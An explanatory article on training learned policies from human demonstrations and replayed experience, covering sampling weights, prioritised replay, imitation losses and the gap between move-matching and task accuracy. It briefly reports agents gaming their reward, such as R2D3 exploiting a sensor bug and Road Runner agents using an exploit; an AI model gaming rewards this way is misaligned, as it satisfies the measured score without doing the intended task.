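# Human demonstrations as training data for learned policies: sampling weight, imitation and accuracy

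## What does it mean to train a policy on human demonstrations and saved experience?

A policy is a rule that picks an action, or assigns a probability to each possible action, based on the situation that a robot, game character or dialogue program is in. Writing such rules by hand is hard, so researchers usually have a neural network learn them. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and shifts toward the actions that bring more reward. In imitation learning, someone who can already do the task performs it, and the policy learns to act as they did. Many systems combine the two by saving the policy's own past play, adding recordings of people doing the same task, and training on both.

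In a simple example, a video game character starts on square 0 of a corridor and has to reach a coin on square 10. The player can walk, which moves the character one square to the right, or jump, which moves it two squares and clears whatever lies between. Square 5 is a pit, and landing in it ends the game. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1 point, and nothing else earns points. A wall behind the coin prevents overshooting. A transition is one step of play, stored as the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, such as (square 8, jump, 1 point, square 10).

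### Learning from reward

At square 0 neither button gives an immediate reward, so reinforcement learning compares them by estimating the long-run reward if the player takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards. This estimate is the Q-value, Q(s, a). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, here 0.9. Jumping from square 8 reaches the coin at once, so it is worth 1. Jumping from square 6 leads to square 8, so it is worth 0.9. At square 4, jumping is worth 0.81, while walking leads straight into the pit and is worth 0. Once the estimates are accurate, the policy can press the button with the higher Q-value.

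They start out wrong, and training corrects them by shrinking a value loss. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, give the standard form, an average over stored transitions of

(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Here r is the reward the step brought, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The first two terms form a target, and the loss is the squared gap between the target and the current estimate. (In practice an older, frozen copy of the network computes the target, so that it doesn't move with every update.)

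The formula doesn't depend on who pressed the button or when. The transition (square 6, jump, 0 points, square 8) records a fact about the game that stays true however much the policy changes. The learner can therefore store its transitions in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it repeatedly.

An old transition can become more useful with time. If every estimate starts at zero, the step from square 6 to square 8 has a target of zero, and the learner gets nothing from it. Once the learner has found from another transition that jumping from square 8 is worth 1, the same stored step has a target of 0.9, and the learner can correct its estimate. Value spreads backwards from the coin in this way, one step at a time. Drawing stored transitions at random also breaks up the runs of near-identical steps that make training unstable. Hosu and Rebedea credit this technique, experience replay,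 to a 1993 report by Long-Ji Lin. It assumes that the game stays the same, since a change such as moving the pit would make some of the stored transitions wrong.

### When reward is rare

By the same arithmetic, a learner that relies on reward alone can't improve until it finds the coin by chance. If no stored transition contains a point, every target is zero and there is nothing to correct. A common exploration rule, ε-greedy, usually takes the best-rated action and otherwise a random one, but while all the ratings are equal, this amounts to pressing buttons at random.

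Random pressing works well enough in the corridor because it clears the pit 11 times in 32, so the character soon reaches the coin. If there were ten pits before the coin, each five squares beyond where the character lands after the previous one, the chance of clearing them all would be (11/32)¹⁰, or about one attempt in 43,000.

Rewards in real tasks can be even harder to reach by random exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character explores a labyrinth, the first reward is a key. To get it, the player must go down two ladders, cross a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder, choosing from 18 actions every four frames. Hosu and Rebedea add that the game doesn't penalise standing still, so the buffer fills with steps that make no progress. The problem also occurs outside games. In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2016) trained a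 program to book cinema tickets through conversation, and a learner that explored at random never completed a booking in thousands of tries.

### What a recording adds

A demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task. Suppose a person plays the one-pit corridor, walking wherever it is safe and jumping only at square 4. The recording has nine presses, and the player reaches the coin on the last one.

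One way to use the recording is to put its nine transitions in the replay buffer and train with the value loss as before. The buffer then holds a step that earned a point, so value can spread back from that step to square 0 without the policy first having to reach the point by chance. The policy can still improve on the person's route. Based on the recording alone, walking at square 8 is worth 0.9. Jumping there is worth 1, which the policy can learn the first time it tries the jump. It can't learn this without trying, because the recording has no entry for jumping at square 8 and the value loss alone doesn't correct the estimates for untried actions.

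The other way is behaviour cloning, which ignores reward. It treats the recording as nine examples, each pairing a square with the button the person pressed there, and adjusts the network to make those presses more probable, as in ordinary supervised learning. A perfect clone walks eight times, jumps once and reaches the coin in nine presses. A player who jumped every time would need only five, landing on squares 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, but cloning does not push the policy toward the shorter route. Santana points out that the method assumes the demonstrator acts optimally.

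Santana's definition allows the demonstrator to be a person, a scripted controller or an already trained policy. The distinction matters for any claim about human data, because a script doesn't have human skill or habits.

### Early attempts

By 1996, robotics researchers had been programming assembly robots by showing them the task for about twenty years. That year, Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* examined which parts of a reinforcement learner a demonstration could speed up. In its best-known result, a robot arm learned to balance a pole reliably in one trial after watching a person do it for 30 seconds. Without a demonstration, it needed 10 to 20 trials.

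The robot gained from the recording by using it to learn a model of how the pole moves, then working out its own policy from that model rather than copying the person's movements. A model also helped in a simulated task, where the learner had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. A teacher supplied five successful trials. A policy that started from those trials could pump the pendulum up right away, but then took as long as an untrained one to learn to balance it at the top. Schaal argued that a value estimate is accurate only if the learner has explored situations and actions densely, and five trials cover very few of them. When the learner could also practise inside a model built from the demonstration, it managed the whole task in two or three trials.

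Twenty years later, several groups tried putting demonstrations into the replay buffers of deep networks. Hosu and Rebedea recorded 1.2 million frames of a person playing Montezuma's Revenge, about five and a half hours, and kept them in a second buffer. Half of each 32-transition batch came from the person and half from the learner. This method scored only 218 points, against 177.1 for random play. Test games began from states taken from human play, which helps explain why random play scored at all. Hosu and Rebedea attributed the poor result to the game's sparse rewards, which left few rewarded steps even in hours of human play. Their other method, which started training games from saved states in a person's game, scored 379.1, though with more than three times as much training.

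Lipton and colleagues got better results with less data. They put 100 conversations in the buffer before training began, and found that none of their learners worked without this step. Even a single successful booking could be enough to start learning, and adding more conversations did not reliably help. The demonstrations came from a simple rule-based program that succeeded only 18.3% of the time. With a simulated customer, the standard learner ended up succeeding 27% of the time and their own method about 50%, so both outperformed the program. This is good evidence for the value of showing a learner that a reward exists, but it doesn't show whether human demonstrations would have the same effect.

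AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was the most famous use of human play from those years, but it did not use a replay buffer of human games. Its training began with behaviour cloning on 30 million positions from an online Go server. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, report that the cloned policy picked the expert's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen in training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. They then trained a copy of it further by reinforcement learning on games against earlier versions of itself. The new policy won more than 80% of its games against the cloned one.

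### Two meanings of accuracy

The 57% and the 80% are both called accuracy, but they measure different things. Task accuracy is how well a policy does the task, measured as a score or a success rate. Move-match accuracy is how often the policy picks the action that a person picked in the same situation. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) uses move-match accuracy as its main automatic measure of whether a chess program plays like a human.

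In the corridor, imitation and accuracy can differ almost completely. We can compare three policies with the cautious person's recording at the nine squares where that person pressed a button.

| Policy | Presses that match the person's | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect clone | 9 of 9 (100%) | Coin in 9 presses |
| Always walk | 8 of 9 (89%) | Falls into the pit every time |
| Always jump | 1 of 9 (11%) | Coin in 5 presses |

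Switching the policy from "always jump" to "always walk" raises move-match accuracy from 11% to 89% but cuts the success rate from 100% to zero. Move-match accuracy counts every press equally, while success depends on the press at square 4.

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go entirely from games against itself. To find out what human data would have contributed, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Prediction accuracy and playing strength also diverged, though less, when the researchers compared network designs. Merging two separate networks into one slightly lowered accuracy but added about 600 Elo points of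 playing strength, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four.

Imitating people more accurately can also make a policy play better. While the original AlphaGo's policy was still learning from experts, small improvements in predicting their moves brought large improvements in strength, presumably because the experts played much better than the network did. Reinforcement learning then produced a stronger policy, but the full program played better when it used the cloned one to suggest moves for its lookahead search. Silver, Huang and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one.

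Sometimes the goal is for a policy to act like a person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) treats matching human chess play at a chosen level of skill as a separate goal from winning, and introduced a model called Maia for it. An ordinary chess engine set to a lower strength still doesn't play like a person of that level. Programs that score highly may not play like people either. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) combined replayed human play with an imitation loss. It notes that programs playing the Atari game Road Runner typically reach superhuman scores through an exploit that differs greatly from human play.

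Anyone who trains a policy on both human demonstrations and saved experience has to decide how much the demonstrations should count. They are usually a small fraction of the stored experience, but a designer can sample them more often than their share of the data or give them more weight in the loss. The extra weight may make the policy more accurate at the task or more like people, but the policy may also pick up the demonstrator's mistakes along with the skill.

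## How are demonstrations drawn more often than other experience?

In the simplest form of replay, the learner draws every stored transition with equal probability. The demonstration share ρ, the fraction of a training batch that comes from demonstrations, then equals their share of the buffer and falls as the learner plays. If a designer loads 50,000 demonstration transitions before training, every batch at first consists of demonstrations. After the learner adds 950,000 transitions of its own, the share falls to 5%, or one or two transitions in a batch of 32.

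Uniform sampling is still the default for learners that reuse old experience, according to *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026). Robot-learning systems that don't sample uniformly mostly use a simple fixed rule, such as taking half of each batch from each of two sources.

### Loading the recordings and keeping them

Lipton and colleagues filled their booking program's replay buffer in advance with a rule-based program's conversations, a technique they called replay buffer spiking. It gives demonstrations a large weight early and none later. A replay buffer usually has a fixed capacity, and once it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest one, so the demonstrations are replaced first. The learner can manage without them if it has found rewards of its own by then, but otherwise the buffer again holds only unrewarded steps.

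Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), an Atari learner by Hester and colleagues, avoids this by never overwriting the demonstrations. It first makes 750,000 updates on demonstrations alone. Then it starts to play, and when the buffer fills up, it discards only its own oldest transitions. The demonstration share therefore has a minimum, though a low one. The human player supplied between 5,574 and 75,472 transitions per game, which in a buffer of one million would be 0.6% to 7.5% of each batch under uniform sampling.

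Sets of robot recordings can be even smaller. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) recorded a person guiding a robot arm by hand through tasks such as putting a peg in a hole. They collected 100 recordings per task, each about 25 steps long, and kept all of the roughly 2,500 transitions in the buffer permanently. Once the robot had taken 100,000 steps of its own, uniform sampling would draw about 2.4% of each batch from the person's recordings.

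### Adding a bonus to the priority

DQfD and the robot learner therefore both use prioritised replay, a method from *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015). It draws a transition more often when the learner's value estimate for it is further off, as measured by the prediction error δ, the gap that the value loss squares. Once the learner has corrected its estimate for a transition, δ is 0 and replaying that transition has little benefit.

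The probability of drawing transition i is

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

where p_i is the transition's priority and the sum runs over the whole buffer. The priority is |δ_i| plus a small constant, which leaves even a perfectly predicted transition some chance. The exponent α sets how much priorities matter. At α = 0 every transition is equally likely, and at α = 1 the probability is proportional to the priority. Because recomputing every error after every update would be too expensive, the learner updates a transition's error only when it draws that transition. New transitions enter with the highest priority so far, so that the learner sees each of them at least once.

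Schaul and colleagues designed the method for a learner's own experience but suggested that a designer could also raise the priority of transitions from human experts. Hester and colleagues did this in DQfD by setting the small constant to 1.0 for demonstration transitions and 0.001 for the learner's own, with α = 0.4.

How much more often the learner draws a demonstration than one of its own transitions depends on their errors. If both have zero error, their priorities are 1.0 and 0.001, and the learner draws the demonstration (1.0 / 0.001)^0.4 ≈ 16 times as often. If both have an error of 0.5, the priorities are 1.5 and 0.501, and the ratio is only (1.5 / 0.501)^0.4 ≈ 1.6. One of the learner's own transitions with an error of 0.999 has the same priority as a demonstration with zero error.

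In a buffer of 50,000 demonstration transitions and 950,000 others, those two ratios would give demonstrations about 45% and 7.5% of each batch. DQfD therefore has no set demonstration share, which Hester and colleagues count as an advantage because the share adjusts to the game. They plotted how often DQfD drew demonstrations, relative to uniform sampling, for five games. In the hardest games, such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, demonstrations made up a growing share of the batches during training. The researchers attributed this to the learner reaching new screens where the recordings became useful. In most other games, the ratio settled at a nearly constant level that differed by game.

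Vecerik and colleagues used a similar rule with α = 0.3. Their priority is the sum of the squared prediction error, a bonus for demonstrations, and a term for how strongly the value estimate pushes the policy to change its action.

### Drawing from a separate buffer

A designer can set the share of demonstrations directly by storing them in a separate buffer and choosing how often to draw from it. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) did this in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* for R2D3, a learner for tasks in a simulated 3D world. Three people recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. R2D3 fills each place in a batch of 32 independently, drawing from the demonstration buffer with probability ρ and from the buffer of its own experience otherwise.

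The random choice allows demonstrations to make up a very small share of each batch on average. If a designer instead reserved a fixed number of places in every batch of 32, the smallest share above zero would be one in 32, about 3%. With ρ = 1/256, R2D3 draws on average one demonstration every eight batches.

R2D3 also uses prioritised replay, but separately inside each buffer, so a run of surprising new experience can change which of the learner's own steps it replays without reducing the human share. It draws sequences of 80 steps because the tasks require memory and a single step out of context would give the network too little information. The network processes the first 40 steps only to build up its memory, and the loss covers the last 40.

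Other systems reserve a fixed share of each batch for demonstrations. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) describes a successor to DQfD that takes 25% of every batch from an expert's buffer throughout training and drops the initial phase of training on demonstrations alone. Gulcehre and colleagues compare R2D3 with "DQfD" at ρ = 0.25, a figure that fits this successor rather than the original, which had no fixed share.

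The most common fixed rule is to draw half of each batch from earlier data, such as demonstrations, and half from the policy's own experience. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) calls this symmetric sampling. Its method, RLPD, keeps the two kinds of data in separate buffers and samples uniformly from each. The buffer for the policy's own experience starts empty. Hosu and Rebedea had already split their Montezuma's Revenge batches in half this way, but RLPD made the rule a standard choice. *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it throughout training to learn simulated manipulation tasks from expert demonstrations.

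Human data often makes up much less than half of each batch, though, even when half of the batch comes from a separate buffer. RLPD accepts earlier data of any origin and quality, and much of the data used to test it came from other policies. One test dataset, for tasks with a simulated robot hand, had 500 trajectories, of which people recorded only 22 and a policy cloned from those recordings produced the rest. If the trajectories were of similar length, human steps made up about 2% of each batch. The robot system in *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training* (2026) also draws half of each batch from a "demo buffer", which holds human corrections and the 20 fastest successful runs so far in training.

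The share of demonstrations in the sampled data can also vary without a bonus that favors them. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights each stored trajectory by how likely the current policy is to take the same actions. Under this rule, a human demonstration gains weight only as the policy's behavior becomes more like it.

### When a fixed share is oversampling

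A share of the batch doesn't reveal by itself whether the learner draws demonstrations more often than its other experience. That also depends on how many of each it has stored. If the buffers hold N_D demonstration transitions and N_A others, and the learner draws uniformly within each, it draws a given demonstration transition

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [N_A / N_D]

times as often as one of its own. With 50,000 demonstration transitions and 950,000 others, the second factor is 19. The table compares the rules at that point in training.

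| Sampling rule | Demonstration share | Draws per demonstration transition, relative to one of the learner's own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 5% | 1 |
| DQfD's bonus, all errors 0 | 45% | 16 |
| DQfD's bonus, all errors 0.5 | 7.5% | 1.6 |
| ρ = 1/4 | 25% | 6.3 |
| ρ = 1/2 | 50% | 19 |
| ρ = 1/256 | 0.4% | 0.07 (about one thirteenth) |

At ρ = 1/256, the learner draws each human step less often than it would under uniform sampling, though the demonstrations still have an influence. The learner oversamples demonstrations only when ρ exceeds their share under uniform sampling, which is 5% here.

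The same value of ρ can undersample demonstrations early in training and oversample them later. When the learner has stored only 10,000 transitions of its own, demonstrations are 83% of the data, and ρ = 1/2 draws each recorded transition one-fifth as often as each of the learner's own. Once the learner's own transitions outnumber the recorded ones, ρ = 1/2 oversamples the demonstrations.

Even at ρ = 1/256, R2D3 may have drawn human demonstrations on its Baseball task somewhat more often than uniform sampling would have. The task's 100 recordings averaged 492 frames, which gives roughly 1,100 sequences, since a new one starts every 40 steps. The buffer for the agent's own experience had a capacity of 500,000. If that capacity is measured in sequences, as the description suggests, human sequences were about 0.2% of the total when the buffer was full, but about 0.4% of those sampled.

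### Weighting a separate loss

Instead of changing how often the learner sees a demonstration, a designer can change what the learner does with it. DQfD's total loss is

J = J₁ + λ₁J_n + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2

J₁ is the usual one-step value loss, and J_n is a ten-step version of it. J_E is an imitation loss, which is positive unless the network values the demonstrator's action above all others by a set margin. J_L2 penalises large network weights to limit overfitting. The coefficients λ set how much each term counts. Hester and colleagues set λ₂, the coefficient on J_E, to 1 for demonstrations and to 0 for the learner's own transitions, so that the network isn't trained to imitate its own mistakes.

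For robots, where an action is a set of continuous motor commands, the imitation loss is usually a squared distance. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) uses

L_BC = Σ ‖π(s_i) − a_i‖²

where π(s_i) is the policy's action in the recorded situation, a_i is the demonstrator's, and the sum runs over the demonstrations in the batch. *Self-Imitation Learning by Planning* (2021) puts one coefficient on the reward-driven part of the policy update and another on this loss.

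The coefficient and the share of demonstrations interact because L_BC is a sum, so doubling the number of demonstrations in the batch roughly doubles its influence even if the coefficient stays the same. *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022) uses both. Each batch has 64 transitions from people who steered a robot in virtual reality and 64 from the robot's own experience. The imitation loss covers only the human half, and a coefficient balances it against the reward-driven loss so that the robot follows the person in familiar situations and still learns to handle new ones.

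Oversampling demonstrations gives more weight to every loss that applies to them, including the value loss, while raising λ₂ gives more weight only to the imitation loss. A method can therefore emphasize demonstrations in one way and not the other. RLPD draws half of each batch from earlier data but has no imitation loss. The DQfD successor in *Observe and Look Further* trains its value estimates on all the expert's recordings but applies the imitation loss only to the best one.

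### What importance correction undoes

Drawing a transition more often is closely related to multiplying its loss, provided a loss already applies to that transition. In *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) proved that any non-uniform sampling rule has the same expected gradient (the average direction and size of the update) as uniform sampling with a suitably reweighted loss. In the example with 50,000 demonstration transitions and 950,000 others, setting ρ = 1/2 is equivalent on average to sampling uniformly and multiplying each demonstration's loss by 10 and each other loss by about 0.53.

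Drawing demonstrations more often produces less noisy updates than increasing the weight of their loss. With uniform sampling, a batch of 32 has 1.6 demonstrations on average, and about one batch in five has none. Multiplying their loss by 10 makes the policy change sharply toward the demonstrations whenever a batch includes some. With ρ = 1/2, a batch has about 16 demonstrations at normal weight, so their influence is steadier.

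Prioritised replay normally includes a step that removes the extra weight again. It multiplies each update by an importance weight,

w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored transitions and β sets the strength of the correction. At β = 0 there is none. At β = 1, the probability of drawing a transition times its weight is P(i) × 1/(N · P(i)) = 1/N, the same for every transition. The expected update is then exactly the uniform one. Applied to the half-and-half example, full correction would give each demonstration a weight of 0.1 and each other transition a weight of 1.9. The learner would draw a demonstration ten times as often as under uniform sampling and count it one tenth as much each time.

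With full correction, drawing demonstrations more often doesn't give them more weight in the expected update and only changes the noise of learning. This can still help. Schaul and colleagues point out that a gradient is reliable only close to the network's current parameters, so many small steps on a badly predicted transition are safer than one large step. They also divide all the correction weights by the largest one, so that the correction can only shrink an update.

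DQfD raises β from 0.6 to 1 during training. It draws a demonstration transition 16 times as often as one of the learner's own when both have zero error, so the demonstration starts with about three times the influence (16^(1 − 0.6) ≈ 3) and ends with the same influence. Vecerik and colleagues set β = 1 from the start because they wanted the robot to learn about the correct distribution throughout. Their priority bonus therefore never gives demonstrations extra weight in the expected update. RLPD doesn't correct for how often it draws data, so its half-and-half rule changes what the network learns to fit.

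Saxena and Scheinker dropped full correction because they found that it cancelled their rebalancing. In one of their experiments, a simulated grid world with no human data, leaving the extra weight in improved results in a remote part of the map and made value estimates less accurate elsewhere. Only 5% of the 40,000 stored transitions came from the remote part. When the learner drew half of each batch from there, its success rate from starting points in that part rose from 88% to 99%, and the typical error of its value estimates there fell from 3.33 to 1.06. In the rest of the map, which the same network also had to fit but now saw less often, the error rose from 0.31 to 0.72.

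### Why long recordings count for more

All of these rules set how much weight demonstrations get as a group. Within the group, a learner that draws single transitions weights each recording in proportion to its length. Suppose the buffer has two recordings of the corridor game, one by the cautious player, who needed nine presses, and one by a player who jumped every time and needed five. Nine of the 14 transitions, or 64%, come from the slower player.

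Human recordings of a single task vary a good deal in length. In R2D3's Push Blocks task, they averaged 683 frames with a standard deviation of 270. A recording one standard deviation above the average is 2.3 times as long as one a standard deviation below it, and gets about 2.3 times the weight. The additional steps may come from a harder starting position, or from hesitation, detours and repeated attempts, which the policy may or may not learn to imitate.

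A learner can give recordings equal weight by first picking a recording at random and then a step within it. With M recordings, each step in a recording of length L then has probability 1 / (M · L). Picking short segments first, such as R2D3's 80-step sequences, still favors long recordings because they contain more segments. The trajectory weights in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* also favor long recordings. Every step gets the weight of its whole trajectory, so a trajectory with twice as many steps as another with the same weight is drawn twice as often.

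Prioritised replay could reduce the problem, because the learner soon predicts the value of standing still accurately and would then replay those steps less. DQfD's bonus for demonstrations largely prevents this reduction. An idle step with zero error would get 8% as many draws as a step with an error of 0.5 if the constant were 0.001, but it gets 85% as many with the demonstration constant of 1.0.

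## Why does extra weight pull a policy toward human behaviour?

If demonstrations make up a share ρ of each training batch, the average update is

ρ · g_demo + (1 − ρ) · g_agent

where g_demo is the average gradient on demonstration transitions and g_agent is the average gradient on the learner's own. Raising ρ moves the update toward g_demo, and where g_demo leads depends on the loss. The gradient of an imitation loss leads toward the person's actions. The gradient of a value loss leads toward accurate predictions of reward, which may favour an action the person never took. A value loss can still make a policy act more like its demonstrators, but only indirectly, because a network can't fit everything equally well and because the policy's estimates affect where it explores.

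### When the weights don't matter

Suppose the learner keeps its Q-values in a table, with a separate entry for each situation and action. The one-pit corridor has nine squares where the player can press either of two buttons, so the table has 18 entries. The cautious player's recording covers nine of them. Correcting one entry leaves the other 17 unchanged, and a squared error has its minimum at the same place whether we multiply it by 1 or by 10. Drawing a transition more often therefore gets its entry to the right value sooner, but doesn't change what that value is. At square 8, the Q-value ends up at 0.9 for walking and 1 for jumping whether ρ is 1% or 90%, as long as the learner keeps trying both actions.

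Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a guarantee for this kind of learner. It watches one long stream of play, by a policy that may be far from the best one, and updates one entry per step. With high probability, every entry comes within ε of its correct value after a number of steps that, for small ε, grows as

1 / (μ_min · (1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

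up to logarithmic factors. Here μ_min is how often the stream visits its least-visited combination of situation and action. The visiting frequencies affect how long learning takes and have no effect on the values it reaches.

The theorem covers a single stream, but a mixed batch has the same bottleneck. If the demonstrators never tried some action, taking a share ρ of each batch from them reduces that action's frequency to (1 − ρ) times its original value. By the same scaling, ρ = 1/2 doubles the number of updates needed to learn the action's value, and ρ = 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At ρ = 1 the action never appears, so μ_min is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) makes this point about any data source that rules out some actions. It adds that an expert's data could be more informative than the formula suggests, because the expert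 already knows which actions are near-optimal.

Even with a table, the weights cancel only if they depend on the situation and the action, and not on what happened next. Suppose a door opens half the time a player tries the handle, so trying it is worth 0.5. A designer keeps only the recordings in which the door opened, and half of the draws of this step come from those recordings. The average target is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the policy learns too high a value for the human's route.

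Prioritised replay has a milder form of this problem, since the size of a prediction error depends on how the step turned out. Fujimoto and colleagues show that prioritised replay without full importance correction in effect raises the error to a power higher than two, which gives outliers too much influence. By their formula, DQfD's initial settings (α = 0.4 and β = 0.6) would give a power of about 2.16 for the learner's own transitions. The estimated value of an action that earns 1 point one time in ten would then settle at about 0.13 instead of 0.10. The bias disappears as β rises to 1, and Schaul and colleagues recommend reaching 1 at the end of training, when unbiased updates matter most.

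### When one network has to fit everything

A neural network has no separate entries. The same parameters produce every estimate, so correcting one changes others. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, describe each round of training as a weighted fit: among all the value functions the network can represent, it looks for the one that minimises

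Σ μ(s, a) · (Q(s, a) − target(s, a))²

where μ(s, a) is the weight on that situation and action. If the network can match every target, the weights cancel as they do in a table. If it can't, they decide which errors remain.

Suppose two rooms look the same to a small network, so it must give jumping a single value in both. Jumping is worth 1 in the room that people visit and 0 in the other, while walking is worth 0.6 in either. With equal weights, the network values jumping at 0.5, and the policy walks in both rooms. If demonstrations raise the first room's weight to 90%, the estimate rises to 0.9 and the policy jumps in both. This matches what people do and is correct in the room they visited, but it is wrong in the other room. Saxena and Scheinker's grid world had the same trade-off.

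Giving more weight to the situations an expert would visit did not reliably help a learner when Fu and colleagues tested it on small tasks for which they could compute the best policy exactly. They used no human recordings, but weighted each situation and action by how often the best policy visits it, which resembles having demonstrations from a perfect player. Under realistic conditions, with a replay buffer and limited samples, this weighting raised a small network's average return from 18% of the expert's to 30%, but lowered a larger network's from 23% to 21%. Weighting by the current policy's own visits did better in both cases, at 45% and 39%. When the researchers removed sampling error, the best results came from weightings that spread widely over situations and actions, whereas an expert's recordings concentrate the weight on a narrow route.

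### Steering exploration before any reward

Demonstrations can also change which data the learner collects. At the start of a hard task, the learner's own buffer contains no rewards. All the information about reward is in g_demo, so the estimates rise first along the routes people took. The network extends those higher estimates to situations that look similar, and the policy starts to choose actions that lead to them.

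R2D3 is useful for studying this effect because it has no imitation loss. It applies the same value loss to human sequences and its own. Gulcehre and colleagues compared its behaviour with that of R2D2, the same learner without demonstrations, on two of their simulated 3D tasks.

In Push Blocks, the player has to push a block onto a sensor of the same colour, which opens a door to a room with an apple. R2D3 began to learn from reward only after about 20 billion steps. After 5 billion steps, the researchers plotted its movements over 200 episodes. R2D2 wandered around the room more or less at random, while R2D3 spent much more of its time away from the walls, in the parts of the room that mattered for the task, and moved the blocks considerably more. By 12 billion steps, R2D3 sometimes managed to push blocks into the recess where the sensor was, as people often do, but it had not learned that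 the colours must match for the door to open.

The Baseball task has more stages. The player must find a bat, pick it up, knock a ball off a high stand, pick up the ball and touch it to a sensor, then walk through the door that opens and collect an apple. Gulcehre and colleagues trained five copies of each learner and counted how often each copy completed each stage. After half a billion training steps, no copy received any reward in 200 test episodes, but the R2D3 copies were already picking up the bat and raising it. The R2D2 copies rarely touched the bat, and even less often as training went on. After 4 billion steps, three of the five R2D3 copies earned the reward in almost every episode. The other two were stuck at knocking the ball off the stand.

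The two learners differ only in whether they have demonstrations, so the comparison is strong evidence that demonstrations redirected exploration. But it covers only two tasks and doesn't show how the network turned recorded routes into new behaviour.

Once R2D3 found rewards of its own, it could depart from the human method. In a task called Wall Sensor Stack, all three demonstrators stacked two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor. R2D3 instead learned to exploit a bug by pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way, which kept the sensor active afterwards. None of the demonstrations showed this. A value loss has no term that penalises departing from the demonstrations, so the policy could learn whatever behaviour earned reward. After the researchers fixed the bug, they confirmed that R2D3 could learn to stack the blocks.

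### Actions that nobody tried

When a learner has only demonstrations, a value loss does not correct its estimates for actions the demonstrator never took. Suppose the learner trains on the cautious player's recording before it has played the corridor. Walking at square 4 leads into the pit and is worth 0, but the player jumped there, so the recording has no transition for walking. An untrained network still outputs some number for it, say 2. The target for the step from square 3 to square 4 uses the highest estimate available at square 4, so it becomes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, about three times what the recording supports. The error then spreads back toward square 0, just as a real reward would. Because no transition in the recording corrects it, the value loss can fall to zero while the policy still walks into the pit every time.

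Hester and colleagues call such estimates ungrounded. A single fall during play would correct this estimate, but DQfD trains on the recordings before it plays. Hester and colleagues also had real systems in mind, such as vehicles and data centres, where a policy has to act well from its first step.

Their remedy is the imitation loss

J_E = max_a [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

The margin l(a_E, a) is 0 for the demonstrator's action, a_E, and 0.8 for every other action. If the network estimates the value of the human action at 1.0 and an alternative at 1.5, adding the margin brings the alternative to 2.3, and the loss is 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3. Reducing this loss raises the estimate for the human action and lowers the one for the alternative. The loss reaches zero when the human action is ahead by at least 0.8. In the corridor, this pushes the false estimate for walking at square 4 below the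 estimate for jumping, without requiring a fall into the pit.

The value loss is still needed because the margin loss only ranks actions within one situation and doesn't make the values of successive situations consistent with each other. A network trained on the margin loss alone would have no consistent predictions of reward to improve on once it started to play. The ten-step value loss in DQfD also helps by carrying rewards back along a short recording faster than one step at a time.

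### How an imitation loss moves the target

Grounding is harmless when the alternative really is worse. If it is better, the two losses conflict. Keep the same numbers, but suppose that 1.0 and 1.5 are the true values and that the learner has tried both actions. Let v be the weight on each squared value error and e the weight on the margin loss. The combined loss is then lowest at

Q(human action) = 1.0 + e/2v and Q(alternative) = 1.5 − e/2v

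until the gap reaches the margin. At e = 0.2v the estimates are 1.1 and 1.4, and the policy still picks the better action. At e = v they have traded places, at 1.5 and 1.0, and the policy picks the human one. From e = 1.3v onward they stay at 1.65 and 0.85.

More data doesn't fix this by itself, because the minimum of the combined loss has moved. The size of the shift depends on the ratio of e to v. DQfD applies the margin loss only to demonstrations, so the learner's own visits to a situation add to v but not to e. Under uniform sampling, the pull toward the human action fades as those visits accumulate, but a fixed demonstration share maintains it.

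For robots with continuous actions, the squared-distance imitation loss leads to a compromise between two actions instead of a switch. Suppose the best action is a*, the person's action is a_E, and moving away from a* costs k(a − a*)² in reward. With an imitation loss of λ(a − a_E)², the policy settles on

(k · a* + λ · a_E) / (k + λ)

If the best speed for a gripper is 10 cm per second and the person moved it at 4, the policy moves it at 9 when λ is a fifth of k and at 7 when λ equals k.

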